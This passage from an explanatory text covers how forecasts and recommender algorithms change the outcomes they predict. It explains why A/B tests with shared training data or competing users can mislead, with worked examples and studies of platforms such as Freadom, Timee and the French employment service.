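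Suppose the best prediction of a price change is a signal with a variance of 1, funds buy one unit for each point of predicted change, and each unit bought moves the price by β. The price then changes by (1 + β) times the signal, plus noise, while the forecast is still the signal. Trading therefore adds β² to the average squared error. The increase is 0 if β is 0, 0.25 if β is 0.5, and 1 if β is −1. A longer history wouldn't help an analyst tell these markets apart, because none of it contains a trade based on the forecast.

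Testing on past data can also rank two forecasts in the wrong order. In another of Schmitt's examples, a bold forecast uses the whole signal and a cautious one uses a quarter of it. Funds that act on a forecast use up part of the opportunity, so the price moves less than the signal suggests.

| Adoption of the forecast | Error of bold forecast | Error of cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody acts on it) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
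| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The order reverses when adoption passes about 0.44, but past data cover only the first row. Schmitt gives the example of August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed at once. The danger depends on how much money follows a forecast, not on how complex its model is.

To estimate β, a fund can sometimes buy or sell an extra unit at random. The estimate is half the difference between the average price change after buying and the average after selling. Schmitt proves that the error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, but the result covers only immediate effects that are roughly proportional to the amount traded.

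A different problem arose with Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. Its editors chose the stories for each school grade, and Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, tested whether personal recommendations would work better. The app showed about 2,200 different stories in a week, so most children had seen few of the ones a new recommender would pick for them, and those few were not typical of its picks. The researchers used past data to choose between candidate algorithms, but ran a randomised trial to compare the chosen one with the editors' selections.

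### Why an A/B test can also mislead

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. The firm running the test wants to know the *global treatment effect*, which is the difference in results between giving everyone the new version and giving everyone the old one. An ordinary A/B test measures this only if no user's outcome depends on which version other users get.

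That condition fails when both versions learn from the same pool of data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video app that ranks clips by two predictions, the chance that a viewer will finish the clip and the time they will spend on it. A new version gives more weight to time, so it recommends more long videos. The resulting data train the prediction models that both versions use, so the old version's recommendations change too. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error *symbiosis bias*.

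This bias can make the worse version win. Suppose a website recommends one of two cleaning companies to each customer. Company A has satisfied 60% of its many customers. Company B would satisfy 70%, but it has had only four customers, and three were unhappy. A *greedy* version of the site always recommends the company with the better record. An *exploring* version does the same for nine customers in ten and sends the tenth to the other company.

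If everyone gets the greedy version, B keeps its bad record, like the theatre graduates in the earlier hiring example. If everyone gets the exploring version, B's record overtakes A's after B serves about 15 more customers, provided they are satisfied at the true rate. Sending B 15 customers takes 150 customers in total.

| Satisfied customers, out of 10,000 in total | Greedy version | Exploring version |
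|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same version | 60.0% | 68.9% |
| A/B test with shared data | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| A/B test with separate data | 60.0% | 68.8% |

With shared data, the greedy version learns from the other version's customers that B is better. It then recommends B to everyone, while the exploring version still sends a tenth of its customers to A. A firm that chose the greedy version based on this test would do well with these two companies, because their records are now accurate. But if a third company joined and had an unlucky start, nothing would correct its record.

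Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that this reversal occurs beyond a single example. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its total loss, compared with always making the best recommendation, grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, its loss stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive. In the cases they studied, a test with shared data selects the wrong algorithm if the worse one explores too little, but still selects the right one if the worse one explores too much, because each algorithm's result includes the losses from its own experiments.

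They also propose a check for firms that roll out a new version in steps. If overall results get worse as more users get the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong version. In the cleaning example, overall satisfaction falls from 69.2% when 50% of customers get the greedy version to 68.4% when 90% do and 60% when 99% do. But it rises slightly between 10% and 50%, so a firm that stopped at 50% would not see the decline.

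Brennan and colleagues found signs of shared-data bias in a test on a large commercial recommender. The new version promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. People in the other countries also watched or read more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. Comparing the two groups would then understate the effect, because the comparison group got part of the treatment. The evidence is a correlation between countries, so other similarities between them could explain some of it.

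Users can also affect one another by competing. Suppose 200 people are looking for work and employers have 100 vacancies. Half of the job seekers get a new recommender and take 60 of the jobs, leaving 40 for the rest. The A/B test shows success rates of 60% and 40%, but if everyone used the new recommender, there would still be only 100 jobs. Ranked items compete in the same way. If a platform boosts 1% of its new videos, those videos overtake the others, but if it boosts all of them, none gains an advantage over the other new videos.

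### Keeping the two versions apart

The most direct remedy for shared data is to let each version learn only from its own users. This gives nearly the right answer in the cleaning example. However, each version then has less data than it would have if everyone used it, which may reduce one version's performance more than the other's. The problem is worst when only a small share of users gets the new version. In that case, the firm can compare those users with an equally small group using a copy of the old version that learns only from that group's data. But large platforms run many tests at once, and storing separate models for each is expensive.

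Si's alternative keeps all the data but weights it. Suppose half the users have the new version and half have the old one, and long videos make up 60% of views under the new version and 20% under the old. Long videos would then make up 40% of the pooled data, which matches neither version. The new version accounts for 75% of long-video views but only 50% of users, so when the firm trains the new version, it gives each long-video view a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A third of short-video views come from the new version, so each short-video view gets a weight of two-thirds. Long videos then make up 60% of the weighted data, as they would if everyone had the new version. The firm uses separate weights to train the old version. Si tested the method in simulations. Brennan and colleagues warn that a real platform may find it hard to estimate the probabilities used to calculate the weights.

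A firm can also assign each cluster of users with similar tastes to a single version. The versions still share data, but each then learns about its users mostly from people who have the same version. Brennan and colleagues compared clustering with separating the data, and with splitting both users and items so that each group sees only half of the catalogue. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary test sometimes overstated an algorithm's success almost tenfold. All three designs reduced the bias, clustering the least. Clustering also gave less precise estimates, but it let both versions use all the data and items.

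When users compete for the same jobs, the clusters should be whole labour markets. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, used this design to test a new recommender on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts. Workers save the kinds of job they like and get a message when an employer posts a shift. The old recommender concentrated on popular jobs, even those with few shifts to fill, while the new one directed more attention to employers who were short of workers. In January 2026, everyone in Aomori prefecture got the new recommender, and neighbouring Iwate kept the old one.

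Over the next month, the number of shifts filled through the platform rose in Aomori relative to Iwate. But the share of posted shifts that employers filled did not detectably change, and neither did the number of workers who had saved each job. Sekiya and colleagues point out that workers build up their lists of saved jobs gradually, so a month may be too short. Their simulations had predicted that the share of job seekers who find a shift in each round would rise from 57.6% to 70.0%. Because the test compared only two prefectures, anything else that changed in Aomori that month could also have affected the result.

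Longer follow-up helps with slow responses, as it did in the sleep-reminder experiment, but it also gives users more time to affect one another. Another option is a *switchback* experiment, which gives everyone the same version at any one time and alternates between versions. This avoids competition between users of different versions, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. In the cleaning example, the greedy version would start with the ratings that the exploring version had just collected.

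A platform that treats only some areas can still affect the others. Bonuses for taxi drivers in one zone can draw them away from the next, so a plan that increases total trips may leave some riders waiting longer. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studies a platform that randomises bonuses by zone in each half-hour and uses the results to choose a plan. In a simulation based on New York trips, six months of such data reproduced the exact conditions needed to judge only 17% to 19% of the plans. The researchers therefore estimated the others from similar conditions and added a margin for the error this could cause. In the scenario where bonuses harmed only poorly served zones, 0.06% of the plans their method chose broke the limit on harm, compared with 16% when the platform relied on the estimates alone. The method chose no plan in about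 a quarter of the runs.

### A trial that may have understated the benefit

The Freadom trial lasted two weeks and included only children who had already looked at 60 or more stories. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) reports both the trial and five months of use afterwards. Among 7,750 children in the trial, the recommender raised engagement by 60% in the one section of the app that used it and by 14% across the whole app. Engagement here means opening, starting and finishing stories, and the researchers had no measure of how much the children learned.

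After the trial, students had to pass an eligibility threshold to get personal recommendations, so the researchers could compare those just above it with those just below. The estimated effect for the groups that got the recommender during this period was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. Social programmes usually do worse when they expand, but a recommender may do better because every new user adds data about which stories suit which children, and because it can learn from responses to its own choices as well as the editors'. A short trial ends before much of that learning has happened.

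Agrawal and colleagues conclude that trials of algorithms may give a lower limit for the effect at scale. One app is weak evidence for a general rule, and the two estimates cover different students, so part of the gap between them may not be due to scale. The benefit also came mostly in each student's first weeks and shrank as students used up the stories that suited them best. A firm that measured only those weeks would overestimate the lasting benefit. Once students have used up those stories, the firm would gain more from adding stories than from improving the algorithm.

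### From a model to two experiments in France

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, used experiments to redesign a recommender for the French public employment service. They began with a model of someone deciding whether to apply for a job. If *a* is the chance that the person applies and *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, the value of showing them the vacancy is proportional to:

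*p* × −ln(1 − *a*)

For small *a*, this is close to *p* × *a*, the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire. It rises faster as *a* grows, because people tend to value a job more if they are likely to apply for it.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of success | Value (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1.1 |
| B | 10% | 12% | 1.3 |
| C | 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

In this example, B is worth most to the job seeker, but a recommender that predicts applications ranks A first, and one that predicts success ranks C first.

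The researchers started with two algorithms. One matched vacancies to people's stated criteria, such as occupation and wage, and the other learned from past hires. Their rankings differed so much that the vacancy the second algorithm ranked first for a person was, on average, 2,027th on the first algorithm's list.

In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers, of whom 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of the two algorithms or by one of three mixtures. One mixture, which took the half of the vacancies with the best hiring scores and ordered them by stated criteria, got the highest ratings. It also got about 15% more clicks than the criteria algorithm, which had a click rate of 4.2%. Differences in applications were less certain, and only three people got a job from the lists.

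These results suggested that both desirability and the chance of success mattered, as the model predicted. The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict applications and rebuilt the hiring algorithm to use its predictions along with people's stated criteria.

In June 2023, Bied and colleagues invited 150,000 job seekers, and 30,973 took part. Both new algorithms drew about twice as many applications as the criteria algorithm. A mixture of the rebuilt hiring algorithm and the stated criteria led to about three times as many hires, but hires were so rare that this is weak evidence. They also used the responses to estimate the value of each list under their model. By this estimate, the rebuilt hiring algorithm's list came close to the best possible one, slightly ahead of the list from the algorithm that predicted applications.

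Everyone in both experiments got recommendations, so the results can't show whether the lists helped people find work. The model also leaves out competition between job seekers. If the employment service sent the same attractive vacancy to thousands of people, each person's chance of getting it would fall, and the ranking that was best for a single job seeker might no longer be best for all of them.

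### What near-ties can show

Outsiders can rarely randomise what a platform shows, although the Powermeter extension did so on users' own screens. They can sometimes compare items with nearly equal scores instead. A platform that ranks by score may place an item with 0.701 above one with 0.699, even though the two are almost equally suitable. If items that barely won first place get many more clicks than items that barely missed it, the position is probably the cause. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design, and the Freadom researchers used the same idea at their eligibility threshold.

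Hardt and colleagues used a 2015 study of search advertising that relied on this method. In that study, moving an ad from second place to first added 4.8 clicks per 1,000 showings, an increase of about 21% over the second-place average of 23. Moehring's *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* uses a jump in Reddit's ranking formula to estimate how a post's rank affects the number of comments it gets.

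Comparing near-ties measures the effect of position only for items with similar scores. An item that is far better than its rivals may lose less when it moves down. The comparison isolates the effect of position only if nothing else changes at the cut-off. If the platform also gives the first item a larger picture, for example, the estimate includes the effect of the picture.

Hardt and colleagues use the advertising result to put a lower limit on performative power, which concerns a change for all users at once. This requires *no interference*, meaning that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks. The condition is plausible for two strangers searching for a plumber but doubtful on Reddit, where one person's comment can prompt replies from others. It fails when clicks feed into the next ranking. An item that barely wins first place today may then win easily tomorrow, so a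 comparison over several days measures the effects of both the feedback loop and the position.

### What each design identifies

| Design | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| *A single user's response, with everyone else unchanged* | |
| Near-ties in a score | Nothing but position changes at the cut-off |
| Ordinary A/B test | The test is too small to change the shared data or the competition much |
| *The effect of changing the system for all users* | |
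| A/B test with separate or weighted data | Users affect one another only through the data, and each version has enough of it |
| Randomisation by cluster or market | Few links between clusters, and enough clusters to average out local events |
| Switchback | Little carries over from one period to the next |
| *The long-run equilibrium* | |
| Randomisation by market with long follow-up | The experiment lasts until the system and the people using it have stopped adjusting |
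| A model fitted to short experiments | The model describes correctly how people and the system will adjust |

An ordinary A/B test can also measure the effect on all users if they don't compete and the system doesn't learn from them. The long-run equilibrium is much harder to observe in an experiment. The cleaning website might settle within weeks, but workers who choose whether to train according to how employers treat their group would take years to respond. Researchers who can't wait that long have to rely on a model, as Sekiya and colleagues did when they simulated what would happen on Timee after the first month.
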